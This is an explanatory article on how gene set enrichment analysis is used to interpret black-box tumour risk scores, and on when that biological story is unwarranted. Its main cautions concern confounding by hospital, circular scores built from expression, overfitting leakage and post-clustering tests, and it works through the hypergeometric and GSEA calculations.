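# Explaining a black-box tumour risk score with gene set enrichment: how it works and when the biological story is unwarranted

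## Risk scores, gene expression and the three claims an explanation can make

In cancer research, a risk score is a number that a statistical or machine-learned model assigns to a patient. A higher score means a worse expected outcome, such as earlier death or return of the tumour. Researchers compute risk scores from microscope slides, CT scans and molecular measurements. Many of the models are black boxes, which means they don't give a reason for the score that a doctor could check. Gene set enrichment analysis is a common way to look for a reason afterwards. Researchers sort patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, compare the activity of thousands of genes between the two groups' tumours, and test whether genes that share a label, such as "cell cycle" or "lipid metabolism", appear among the differences more often than a chance model predicts. They then use the labels that pass the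 test as the biological explanation of the score. Whether the labels support that explanation depends on exactly what researchers mean by it.

### How a model produces the score

A pathology slide holds a thin slice of tumour coloured with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Its digital scan is too large for a neural network to process in one go. *HIBRID* (Loeffler, Bando and colleagues, 2025), a study of colorectal cancer, used the now-standard workaround of cutting each scan into square tiles, here 256 micrometres wide. It passed every tile through UNI, an image model already trained on over 100 million tissue images, which turned each tile into a list of 1,024 numbers. A second network combined the lists from all the tiles into one summary of the slide, then turned the summary into one number, the risk score. Training adjusted the second network's weights so that patients whose cancer came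 back sooner got higher scores, without specifying which features of the tissue to use.

The team trained its model on a German cohort and then scored 1,404 Japanese patients. These scores are held-out, meaning that the patients' outcomes played no part in the training. The researchers split the patients into risk groups at the median score of the training cohort. This placed 304 of the Japanese patients in the high-risk group and 1,100 in the low-risk group, which shows that the median of one cohort may not divide another in half.

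Scores from scans usually involve more manual work. In *Radiomics reveals the biological basis for non-small cell lung cancer prognostic stratification* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a specialist traced each lung tumour on the CT images, and software computed 851 features of its shape, brightness and texture. Statistical selection reduced these to a short weighted sum. Molecular scores can be even simpler. *A novel prognostic model for Hedgehog signaling pathway-related genes predicts the prognosis* (Liu and Wang, 2026) started from 56 genes linked to one signalling pathway and ended with five. Its formula multiplies each gene's measured activity in a liver tumour by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights run from 0.0483 for BMP2 to 0.2116 for CSNK1D, so one more unit of CSNK1D activity raises the score over four times as much as one more unit of BMP2 activity.

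Anyone can read that formula. The CT score's weights can also be read, but they multiply quantities, such as the texture of a filtered image, that have no biological name. A score computed from slides can't be read even in this limited way. *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence* (Grisi, Faryna and colleagues, 2026) compared four image encoders for prostate cancer. They have between 22 million and 1.1 billion weights, and no single weight stands for a cell type or a growth pattern. The network also combines tiles nonlinearly, so what one tile adds to the score can depend on the others.

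Heatmaps explain a slide model's prediction only in part. Most slide models give each tile an attention weight, roughly its share in the final summary, and software can overlay these weights on the slide as a heatmap. As Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALE*, such a map shows where the evidence lies but not which feature of the tissue drives the prediction, and if the relevant pattern runs through the whole slide, the map may highlight all of it. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same criticism of survival models. According to *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026), researchers still dispute whether attention weights are a faithful explanation at all. Because of these limits, researchers have turned to gene expression.

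### Measuring how good a score is

A survival curve plots, for each time after surgery, the estimated share of patients who are still alive, or still free of the disease. The usual estimate, called the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies the factors (1 − d/n) for all event times up to that time, where d is the number of patients who had the event at each event time and n is the number still under observation just before it. Patients who drop out of the study count towards n until they leave.

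Loeffler and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 2.31 for recurrence or death, meaning that among patients who were still disease-free, those in the high-risk group had a recurrence or died at 2.31 times the rate of those in the low-risk group. If the ratio stays constant over time, the proportion of high-risk patients still disease-free equals the low-risk proportion raised to the power of the ratio. After 24 months, 79.1% of the low-risk group were disease-free, and 0.791 to the power 2.31 is 0.58, close to the 57.6% observed in the high-risk group. When they adjusted for stage, treatment, traces of tumour DNA in the blood and a few other variables, the ratio fell to 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.72. Much of what the score predicts therefore overlaps with things that doctors already measure.

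The concordance index, or C-index, needs no cut-off. It is the share of patient pairs in which the patient who had the event first also had the higher score, counting only pairs where that order is known. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Deep-learning scores from CT scans reach about 0.6 to 0.7 for overall survival, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic Modelling and Adaptive Treatment Monitoring in Radiation Oncology*. At 0.7, three pairs in ten are in the wrong order. Because scores and outcomes often disagree, explaining why a score is high does not yet explain why a patient died.

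### Genes, gene sets and the tests applied to them

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA is the gene's expression. Bulk expression is the RNA level in a piece of tissue, averaged over all the cells in it, cancerous or not. A gene is differentially expressed between two groups when its expression differs by more than ordinary variation between patients would explain. A gene set is a named list of genes that share a function, a location or a form of regulation, or that came from the same earlier experiment.

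Most sets come from three public resources. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a structured vocabulary for what genes do. Its terms cover molecular functions, places in the cell, and biological processes such as DNA replication. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with 39,906 terms. Curators and software attach genes to these terms. A link means that the gene's product has that function, not that the product is active in a given tumour. KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, draws pathways as maps of interacting molecules and reactions, and the genes on a map form a set. It had 588 pathway maps on 20 November 2026. The Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB) holds 35,361 human gene sets, including sets derived from GO and KEGG, markers of cell types, lists of genes that sit on the same stretch of chromosome, and results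 from single publications. Its January 2026 release added several signatures that earlier researchers had built to predict the outcome of cancer (MSigDB release notes, 2026).

With so many sets, some will appear enriched by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a null hypothesis, usually "no difference", were true. If nothing differed, about 1,770 of MSigDB's 35,361 sets would still have p-values below 0.05. Researchers therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they accept. Liu and Wang set it at 0.25 for their enrichment analysis, as did Huang and colleagues, which allows an average of five false positives in a list of twenty.

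Neither number rules out a confounder, which is a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together even though neither affects the other. A confounder produces a real difference, not a false positive, so adding patients only makes the difference more significant.

### The usual procedure

The researcher computes a risk score for every patient who also has expression data and splits the patients at a cut-off. A statistical test then compares each gene between the two groups. This gives either a list of differentially expressed genes or a ranking of all genes from most raised to most lowered in the high-risk group. An over-representation test checks whether the list contains more members of a gene set than expected by chance. GSEA, which gives the approach its name, checks whether the set's members cluster at one end of the ranking. Finally, the researcher selects the significant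 sets and writes a biological explanation from them. *Pathomic model to predict the expression of UQCRH and overall survival*, a study of lung cancer slides, shows how few steps this can take. Median survival was 39.9 months in its high-risk group and 54.07 months in its low-risk group, and the genes that differed between the groups belonged to sets for the cell cycle, DNA replication and DNA repair.

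### Three claims

A sentence like "the score reflects the cell cycle" can mean at least three things. The difference claim is that high-risk and low-risk tumours differ in the expression of a gene set. The model claim is that the score responds to the process the set represents, or to its visible effects. The mechanism claim is that this process causes worse outcomes.

An invented example shows how the three claims differ. Two hospitals, North and South, each contribute 100 patients to a study. North admits people whose cancer is already advanced, and 60 of its patients die within five years, compared with 30 of South's. North's dyes also leave its slides slightly pinker than South's, and its laboratory staff let each tumour lie for an hour before freezing a piece for RNA measurement. Cells cut off from the blood supply increase their expression of genes that respond to low oxygen, so the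 expression of this gene set averages 8 in North's samples and 6 in South's, on a scale where each unit is a doubling.

A model trained on these slides learns to score pinkness, because pinkness predicts death. Suppose its high-risk group has 90 patients from North and 10 from South, and its low-risk group has 10 from North and 90 from South. Given each hospital's death rate, about 57 of the 100 high-risk patients and about 33 of the 100 low-risk patients die within five years, so the score looks useful. The low-oxygen set averages 7.8 in the high-risk group and 6.2 in the low-risk group, a threefold difference. Enrichment analysis picks up this difference, and a reader could easily conclude that the model has detected oxygen-starved tumours, which are known to be aggressive.

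The difference claim is true here, and a second laboratory measuring the same samples would confirm it. The model claim is false because tinting a South slide pink raises its score, whereas changing the tissue without changing the colour has no effect. The mechanism claim is also false because the genes responded after the tumour had been removed, so their response could not have shortened any patient's life. The hospital is the confounder, and a better enrichment test would not expose it because the existing test correctly detected the difference it tests for.

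Each claim needs its own evidence. Comparing expression between the groups can establish the difference claim. Establishing the model claim requires changing the input and observing the score. Qin and colleagues did this with models that classify tissue from slides, generating altered versions of real slides and feeding them back to the same model. For colon tissue, making about 6% of the tiles look more like tumour was enough to push the predicted probability of "tumour" close to 1. They note that they use "counterfactual" to describe a model's behaviour, not in the formal causal sense. Such an experiment can show what a model responds to, but not what makes a cancer deadly. Showing the latter requires intervening on the disease process itself, in cells, animals or patients, or at least a study design that rules out confounders.

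Some papers go beyond these limits. Aleksander and colleagues, for example, write that enrichment analysis with GO lets biologists obtain "mechanistic insights" from expression data. The analysis can suggest a mechanism worth testing, but it cannot establish one.

### Why people want an explanation

One reason to explain a risk score is to build trust in it. *SAGE* calls explainability essential for survival models that support clinical decisions, and Huang and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of CT-based scores to their lack of a biological foundation. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, argue that correlations with established cancer biology help to build confidence in a model, even though they are only associations. Such correlations need caution, because the invented pinkness score would also correlate with cancer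 stage. Performing well in hospitals that had no part in its training is a better reason to trust a score, and the one from Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues has done so.

Other researchers hope to find drug targets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Pathomic Learning Defines Prognostic Subtypes and Molecular Drivers in Colorectal Cancer*, applied the usual procedure to a slide-based score to get a list of candidate compounds. Finding drug targets this way requires the mechanism claim, because blocking a process that accompanies a bad outcome without causing it will not improve the outcome.

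Explanations can also help detect errors, and the model claim is the one that matters for this. Grisi and colleagues trained a model with a small, prostate-specific encoder on 508 patients from a single Dutch hospital. In patients from Brazil its C-index was 0.496, no better than chance. Adding 298 patients from other centres to the training data raised it to 0.663, and the researchers suspect that the first version had relied on peculiarities of the one hospital. Reitsam and colleagues found Black patients over-represented in their high-risk group, though some of the subgroups were small. An enrichment result could hide such faults as easily as reveal them. In the invented case, "response to low oxygen" sounds like plausible biology, so a reader who accepted it would have had less reason to check the dyes.

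### Scores from images and scores from expression

When the score comes from an image, expression is a new measurement that the model never used, so a difference in expression between the risk groups is not guaranteed. Reitsam and colleagues, for example, found no association between the slide-based score and the groupings of colorectal tumours that other researchers had derived from expression. Confounding is still possible with image-based scores, including the pinkness score, because the slide and the RNA come from the same patient and often pass through the same laboratory.

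When the score is itself a sum of expression values, most of the independence disappears. Write the score as S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the expression of gene i and wᵢ its weight. For any other gene j, the covariance with the score is

cov(S, xⱼ) = Σ wᵢ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ),

so every gene that rises and falls with the genes in the formula will tend to differ between the risk groups, unless the terms cancel. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If a gene correlates with the score at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, a split at the median leaves the gene's two group averages about 0.8 standard deviations apart. Outcome does not enter into this calculation, and it would come out the same for weights picked at random.

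Liu and Wang split their liver cancer patients at the median of the five-gene score and ran GSEA on expression data from the same cohort. Cell cycle and DNA replication gene sets were enriched in the high-risk group, which they describe as "activation" of these pathways, and fatty acid metabolism was enriched in the low-risk group. The difference claim may well be true of these tumours. But the score is calculated from five RNA levels, and the enrichment result mainly shows which other genes' expression correlates with those five in liver tumours.

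## From a risk score to a ranked list of genes

Enrichment analysis needs a ranking of genes, or a list taken from one, and any mistake in the ranking carries over into the gene sets it identifies. Most of these mistakes come from using the same data twice or from comparing patients who differ in more than their scores.

### Choosing patients and testing each gene

Many studies take their patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides, expression data and clinical records. In *Succinate metabolism–related gene signatures enable diagnosis and prognostic stratification*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with 260 early-stage liver tumours from TCGA, excluded patients with inadequate follow-up or 30 days or less of recorded survival, and built their risk score on the remaining 241. Excluding deaths in the first month is defensible, since they may be due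 more to surgery than to the cancer, but it means the results apply only to patients who survived that period.

With two risk groups in hand, the researcher compares them one gene at a time. Let d be the gene's average expression in the high-risk group minus its average in the low-risk group, on a scale where one unit is a doubling. The usual test statistic is

t = d / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s is the gene's standard deviation within the groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The program limma, which Liu and Wang used, pulls each gene's s towards the typical value for all genes. This stops a gene from reaching the top just because its s happened to come out tiny.

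Sorting by d and sorting by t can give quite different rankings. With 100 patients per group, a gene A with d = 2 and s = 4 has a t of 3.5, while a gene B with d = 0.5 and s = 0.5 has a t of 7.1, so gene A ranks higher by d but lower by t. Wang, Lu and colleagues counted a gene as different only if its expression at least doubled or halved, with a false discovery rate below 0.05. That rule excludes gene B, although the evidence that it differs is much stronger than for gene A.

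### What a median split throws away

A median split replaces every score with one of two labels. A patient at the 51st percentile gets the same label as one at the 99th but a different label from one at the 49th, even though the 49th and 51st percentile scores may be almost identical. Retraining the model on slightly different data would probably change the labels of some patients near the cut-off.

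The alternative is to correlate each gene's expression with the score itself and rank the genes by the strength and sign of the correlation, r. Splitting patients at the median score instead loses information. If the score follows a bell curve, its upper half averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above the mean, and the correlation between the gene and the high-or-low label is only 0.80r. The test statistic for a weak correlation grows roughly as r√n, where n is the number of patients, so splitting n patients is about as informative as using the full scores of 0.64n patients (0.80² = 0.64). For a cohort of 241, that is like losing 88 patients. A gene with r = 0.2 in that cohort would have a p-value of about 0.002 with the continuous score and about 0.013 after the split, a difference that matters when the analysis covers some 20,000 genes.

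A researcher who wants two groups does better to leave out the middle half of the patients. Comparing the top quarter of scores with the bottom quarter keeps about 81% of the information, because patients near the median add more noise than signal to a comparison of averages.

A split makes sense if tumours come in two kinds and the cut-off falls between them, or if doctors would treat patients differently on either side of it. But the median is unlikely to match a natural boundary, because it depends on who is in the cohort. Wang, Lu and colleagues recomputed the median in their validation cohort, so the same score could count as high risk in one cohort and low risk in the other.

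Some studies instead use an "optimal" cut-off. *An epithelial-mesenchymal transition-related gene signature predicts prognosis, immune infiltration, and drug sensitivity* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does so for colorectal cancer. "Optimal" usually means the cut-off that best separates the two survival curves. Searching for that cut-off makes the p-value for the survival difference too small and lets patients' outcomes influence which group they are put in.

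### Scores for patients the model trained on

Far more information about outcomes leaks into the groups when the researcher explains scores for the same patients the model was trained on. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it reduces its training error by memorising individual patients instead of learning features that recur in others. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative multi-omics analysis of gastric cancer evolution from precancerous lesions to metastasis*, trained a neural network on the expression of 657 genes in 350 patients with stomach cancer. The network had 140,920 weights, about 400 for every patient. Its AUC, here the probability that a patient who had died by a given time had a higher score than one who was still alive, reached 0.930 at three years in the training patients. The survival difference between risk groups had a p-value below 0.0001 in those patients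 and 0.035 in 355 patients from another cohort. Overfitting produces this kind of weaker result in new patients, although the cohorts may also differ in other ways.

Ren and colleagues then compared scores between clinical groups within the training cohort. Scores were higher in stage IV than in stage III, and higher in patients who had not received radiotherapy. A record of who had died might well show the same pattern, so we can infer little from these comparisons about what the network learned from the genes.

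The same thing happens with gene expression. Write a training patient's score as S = M + λY, where M is the score the model would have given without using that patient's outcome, Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and λ is the strength of the memorisation. For the expression xⱼ of any gene j,

cov(S, xⱼ) = cov(M, xⱼ) + λ cov(Y, xⱼ).

The second term compares dead with living patients and doesn't depend on anything the model could detect in a new tumour.

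Suppose that 100 of 200 patients died and that one gene's expression averages 0.6 standard deviations higher in those who died. A network trained on their slides has memorised enough to put 90 of the dead and 10 of the survivors into its high-risk group, but it has learned nothing that would work on new slides. The gene's expression then averages 0.54 standard deviations above the survivors' mean in the high-risk group and 0.06 above it in the low-risk group. The difference of 0.48 has a p-value of about 0.001. The network would split new patients at random, so the difference would disappear.

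Using held-out scores sets λ to zero. These scores can come from a separate cohort or from cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the patients into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every patient has a held-out score. The five models may put their scores on different scales, so it is safer to rank patients within each part before pooling the parts.

Every step that uses outcomes has to stay inside this loop, including selecting genes and choosing between models. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative analysis reveals prognostic value of cuproptosis and copper hemostasis related genes*, fitted 101 combinations of algorithms to lung cancer data and ranked them by their average C-index across the training and validation datasets. Because the validation patients' outcomes helped to pick the model, their scores are no longer strictly held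 out. But choosing among 101 candidates leaks much less information about outcomes than fitting 140,920 weights.

If a model can predict survival, the expression of genes linked to death will differ between its high-risk and low-risk groups even when the groups are based on held-out scores, because more of the high-risk patients die. This supports the claim that the groups differ, but not yet a claim about what the model uses to predict risk.

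### Scores built from gene expression

Computing a score from gene expression introduces circularity that using held-out scores doesn't remove. Researchers build many such scores the same way. They pick a process of current interest, take a published list of genes related to it, keep those that differ between tumour and normal tissue and predict survival, and fit a weighted sum of a handful of them. They then use enrichment analysis of the risk groups to interpret the score biologically.

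The recipe is very common. *Public omics data reuse in gastric cancer* searched PubMed for prognostic signatures or risk models in stomach cancer alone and found 1,812 records from January 2019 to June 2026. That is about 240 a year, though the count depends on the search terms. *Gene signatures for cancer research* estimates that tens of thousands of gene-signature papers of all kinds have been published since 1999.

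The study by Shen and colleagues is the clearest example of this circularity. It concerns the epithelial-mesenchymal transition (EMT), in which cells that line a tissue lose their attachments and become mobile. The team started with 289 genes that differed both between colorectal tumours and normal tissue and between EMT and non-EMT samples. Of these, 35 predicted survival, and eight went into the score. When the researchers compared high-risk with low-risk tumours, the high-risk group showed more activity in gene sets for EMT, the material between cells, and the attachment of cells to that material. They took this as a sign that the scoring system was reliable.

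How much of this follows from the construction alone? Imagine a score that is the plain average of eight genes from one process, where every pair of genes in the process has a correlation of 0.3. Another gene from the same process, which is not in the formula, has a correlation with the score of

(8 × 0.3) / √(8 + 56 × 0.3) = 0.48.

The numerator adds up the gene's covariances with the eight formula genes, and the expression under the root is the variance of those eight genes' sum. After a median split, this outside gene's mean expression differs between the groups by 0.77 standard deviations. With 100 patients in each group, its p-value is well below one in a million, as is that of every other gene in the process. Unequal or negative weights would change these figures. Removing the eight formula genes from the enrichment analysis would not help much, because the other genes in the process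 are correlated with them.

Shen and colleagues also reduced the activity of one of the eight genes, FABP4, in two colorectal cancer cell lines, and the cells grew and migrated less. Tumours grown from such cells in mice were smaller too. This is evidence for a mechanism claim about FABP4, and it doesn't depend on the enrichment analysis.

The circularity can be harder to see when a study has more steps. Wang, Lu and colleagues began with genes related to succinate, a molecule that cells make and use up in producing energy. They kept those that also belonged to a group of genes whose expression rose and fell together and correlated with whether a sample was tumour or normal liver. That group was already rich in cell-division genes. Twelve of the genes they kept predicted survival, among them CDK1, TOP2A and MKI67, which are best known for their part in cell division or as markers of it. The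 team used these twelve to sort the tumours into two subtypes, then built a six-gene risk score from genes that differed between the subtypes.

None of the twelve genes is in the final formula, yet cell-cycle gene sets ranked highest in the high-risk group. They had also ranked highest in the large initial group, in the succinate genes drawn from it, and in the comparison of subtypes. Each analysis used genes or groupings from the one before it, so the later findings add little to the first.

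### Clustering tumours and testing the clusters

The subtypes in that study raise a related problem. A clustering algorithm groups tumours with similar expression, and it returns groups even when no distinct kinds exist. Testing afterwards which genes differ between the groups reuses the data that defined them.

The effect appears even with a single gene. If the gene's expression follows a bell curve across 200 tumours from one population, and the algorithm splits them into a high half and a low half, the halves' means differ by 1.6 standard deviations and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. The test assumes the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the expression values, but the algorithm used those values to make the groups as different as possible.

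Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed this with real cells. They took 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, and clustered them by the expression of 500 genes into groups of 64, 428 and 108. As far as anyone knows, these cells contain no true groups, but the ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters.

Their corrected test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise among datasets that produce the same clusters, if the true averages were equal. It gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed three real cell types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the test can still detect real differences. However, the correction reduces power. In a dataset of penguin measurements, the test failed to separate several pairs of clusters that contained different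 species. It also assumes that the data follow a multivariate bell curve whose spread is known or well estimated.

Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, extended the correction to single features, the case that matters for a gene ranking. They simulated 1,500 datasets in which two groups differed in only two of ten correlated features, then clustered the data and tested features that did not differ. The ordinary p-values for those features were far too small.

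Clustering half of the tumours and testing the other half also fails, because the researcher has to use the second half's expression to assign those tumours to clusters before testing them. Gao and colleagues found the ordinary test badly wrong even after such a split, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) makes the same point about another popular algorithm. Clustering on one kind of data and testing on another avoids the problem. For example, someone who groups tumours by their slides and then compares their expression uses the expression values only once.

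Dong and colleagues clustered 439 lung cancers by expression and reported 2,277 genes that differed between one cluster and the other two. The clusters surely differ in expression, because the algorithm used expression to form them, so the p-values can't show that the clusters are distinct types of lung cancer.

### When the score has learned the hospital

Scores from slides avoid both kinds of circularity, but they can still be confounded by hospital, as the pinkness example showed. Hospitals differ in how they fix, stain and scan tissue, and a network can detect these differences. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. They trained a network to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. Its average AUC, which would be 0.5 for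 guessing, ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. Standard methods for evening out the slides' colours lowered the AUC only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 on average.

Recognising the hospital helps to predict outcome if outcomes differ between hospitals, as they do in TCGA. Cancer stage varied by hospital in all six cancers, and the share of patients free of progression after three years varied in all but lung adenocarcinoma and colorectal cancer.

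Howard and colleagues tested how much models relied on this by training networks to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics under two kinds of cross-validation. In the ordinary kind, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and the test data. In the stricter kind, all of a hospital's slides were in either the training data or the test data. Networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under ordinary cross-validation, but 20 of those were no longer detectable under the stricter kind. For three-year progression in squamous lung cancer, the AUC fell from 0.589 to 0.485, which is no better than guessing. Characteristics that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable. A risk score from ordinary cross-validation can therefore still reflect which hospital a slide came from, even though the model was not trained on the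 patients it was tested on.

Such a score will also find differences in expression. TCGA's molecular data have batch effects of their own, meaning shifts that come from where and how laboratories handled the samples, and hospitals also treat different kinds of patients. Suppose a gene's average expression is δ higher in one hospital's samples than in everyone else's, and that this hospital contributes a share p₁ of the high-risk group and p₂ of the low-risk group. Even if the score has no other connection to the gene, the groups will differ by

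(p₁ − p₂) δ.

In the invented example of the North and South hospitals, the shares were 90% and 10% and δ was 2, which gives the difference of 1.6 found there. Milder cases are harder to notice. With shares of 60% and 40% and a δ of one standard deviation, the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which a comparison of 100 patients per group would usually miss for a single gene. But a delay before freezing, for example, shifts many related genes in the same direction, and these small shifts together can move a whole gene set up the ranking.

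Keeping hospitals apart during training does not fully solve this. A network that has learned from some hospitals that pinker slides mean higher risk will also give high scores to an unseen hospital with pink slides. If that hospital's RNA samples differ as well, the expression difference returns. The more direct remedy is to compare patients within hospitals, by fitting for each gene

x = a + bS + cₕ + error,

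where S is the held-out score and cₕ is a separate shift for each hospital h. Ranking the genes by the t statistic for b then leaves out any constant difference between hospitals. Stage, tumour purity and tumour size can enter the equation in the same way.

This remedy works only if hospitals contribute enough patients with both high and low scores, and many TCGA hospitals contributed only a few patients. It can also remove real biological signal. If one hospital treats more patients with an aggressive form of the disease, part of the true relation between score and expression appears as a difference between hospitals, and the equation assigns that part to cₕ.

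## How enrichment is computed

Over-representation tests and GSEA both compute a p-value for each gene set, but they use different methods and can give different results on the same data.

### Counting genes in a list

An over-representation test starts from a table that sorts every measured gene by two yes-or-no questions: whether it differs between the groups and whether it belongs to the gene set. Monash Bioinformatics Platform's *Making sense of gene and proteins lists with functional enrichment analysis*, a teaching guide, uses this example:

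| | In the set | Not in the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Does not differ | 470 | 15,230 | 15,700 |
| Total | 500 | 15,500 | 16,000 |

The set holds 500 of the 16,000 genes, so 300 genes drawn at random would include 300 × 500 / 16,000, or about 9.4, of its members. The actual list includes 30. Let N be the number of measured genes, M the number in the set, n the number selected and x the number that are both. The probability of finding at least x set members in a random list is

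P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(M, k) C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n), summed over k from x to the smaller of M and n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the lists with exactly k genes from the set, and the denominator counts all possible lists of n genes. In the example the probability is about 2 in 100 million.

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Some programs call the test hypergeometric and others call it Fisher's exact test, but Rivals, Personnaz and colleagues (2007) showed in *Enrichment or depletion of a GO category within a class of genes* that they are the same test. Programs can still report different p-values for the same table. Rivals and colleagues give an example with 20 genes, of which seven differ, six belong to the set and four do both. The formula above gives 0.078. Counting only half the probability of exactly four, a common correction for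 small numbers, gives 0.042. A two-sided test, which also allows for fewer set members than expected, gives 0.155 or 0.122 depending on how the program defines "two-sided". Rivals and colleagues usually prefer two-sided tests, and they found that many programs don't make clear which p-value they compute.

A bigger weakness is the cut-off that produces the list. A gene just below it is ignored, and a gene far above it counts no more than one just above it. If a process changes many genes slightly, few of them may reach the list.

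*PGC-1alpha-responsive genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation are coordinately downregulated in human diabetes* (Mootha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2003) describes this problem in muscle samples from 17 men with normal blood sugar control and 18 with type 2 diabetes. No single gene differed significantly after correction for the number of genes tested. But of 106 genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use oxygen to release energy, 94 had lower average expression in the diabetic men, typically by about 20%. The team developed the first version of GSEA to detect such small, consistent shifts.

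Two years later, *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) introduced the version that most researchers now use. On the diabetes data, this version gave the oxidative phosphorylation set a p-value of 0.008 and a false discovery rate of 0.04. An over-representation test on the same data gave 0.08 and 0.50.

### The running sum

GSEA first ranks all the genes. By default, it ranks them by signal-to-noise ratio, the difference between the two group averages divided by the sum of the two standard deviations (GSEA-MSigDB, *GSEA FAQ*). The program also accepts a continuous label for each patient (GSEA-MSigDB, *GSEA User Guide*), so a researcher can rank genes by their correlation with the held-out score instead of splitting patients at the median.

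The program then goes down the ranking from the top and keeps a running sum. The sum rises at each gene that belongs to the set (a hit) and falls at each gene that doesn't (a miss). After i genes, the two parts of the sum are

P_hit(i) = Σ |rⱼ|ᵖ / N_R, over the set's genes among the first i,

P_miss(i) = (number of genes outside the set among the first i) / (N − N_H).

Here rⱼ is the value the program used to rank gene j, N_H is the number of genes in the set, and N_R is the sum of |rⱼ|ᵖ over all genes in the set. The exponent p, which is unrelated to the p-value, controls how much more a strongly differing gene counts than a weakly differing one. Subramanian and colleagues set it to 1. The enrichment score is the value of P_hit − P_miss furthest from zero. It is positive when the set's genes are concentrated near the top of the ranking and negative when they are concentrated near the bottom.

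Suppose there are ten genes and the set contains those at ranks 1, 2 and 5, with ranking values of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8. These values add up to 4.4, so the first hit raises the running sum by 2.0/4.4. Seven genes are outside the set, so each miss lowers the running sum by 1/7.

| Rank | In the set | Ranking value | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.0 | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | yes | 1.6 | +0.36 | 0.82 |
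| 3 | no | | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| 4 | no | | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| 5 | yes | 0.8 | +0.18 | 0.71 |
| 6 | no | | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 7 | no | | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| 8 | no | | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| 9 | no | | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | no | | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The sum peaks at rank 2, so the enrichment score is 3.6/4.4 = 0.82. If p were 0, every hit would raise the sum by 1/3, whatever its ranking value. The sum would then be 0.67 at rank 2 and peak at 0.71 at rank 5.

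The 2003 version used these equal steps, and sets whose genes clustered in the middle of the ranking could get high scores even though they hardly differed between the groups. Subramanian and colleagues showed this with cells from 15 men and 17 women. A gene set related to receptors on certain immune cells had a p-value of 0.023 with equal steps and 0.54 with weighted ones. For genes that escape the silencing of one X chromosome in women, and so should differ between the sexes, weighting lowered the p-value from 0.007 to below 0.001.

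### From a score to a false discovery rate

To interpret an enrichment score of 0.82, we need to know what scores arise by chance. GSEA estimates this by shuffling the group labels among the patients, ranking all the genes again and recomputing the score, usually 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores with the same sign as the real score that are at least as extreme. If none of 1,000 is, the program prints a p-value of zero, which should be read as below about 0.001. Shuffling the labels keeps each patient's expression values together, which preserves the correlations between genes.

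Shuffling patient labels requires enough patients. There are only 20 ways to label six patients as three high-risk and three low-risk, too few for a p-value below 0.05. GSEA-MSigDB advises shuffling labels only if each group has at least seven samples, and otherwise assigning genes to the set at random. The National Cancer Institute's teaching material notes that the program also has to randomise genes when a researcher supplies a finished ranking. In that case, it has no patient labels to shuffle. Ranking genes with a regression that adjusts for hospital therefore gives a better ranking, but one that the standard program cannot test by shuffling patients. Randomising genes ignores their correlations and can produce more false positives.

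Raw scores are not comparable between gene sets of different sizes, because small sets reach high scores by chance more easily than large ones. GSEA therefore divides each set's score by the average of its shuffled scores with the same sign, which gives the normalised enrichment score. If a 20-gene set scores 0.60 and its shuffled scores average 0.40, its normalised score is 1.5. A 200-gene set that scores 0.50 against a shuffled average of 0.25 gets 2.0, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw score. GSEA-MSigDB still recommends sets of 15 to 500 genes.

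The false discovery rate is estimated by comparing the real normalised scores with the shuffled ones. Suppose 400 gene sets have positive scores and 40 of them, or 10%, score at least 1.8. If 2% of the positive shuffled scores are also at least 1.8, we would expect about eight such sets by chance alone. The estimated false discovery rate at that score is 2% / 10% = 0.20.

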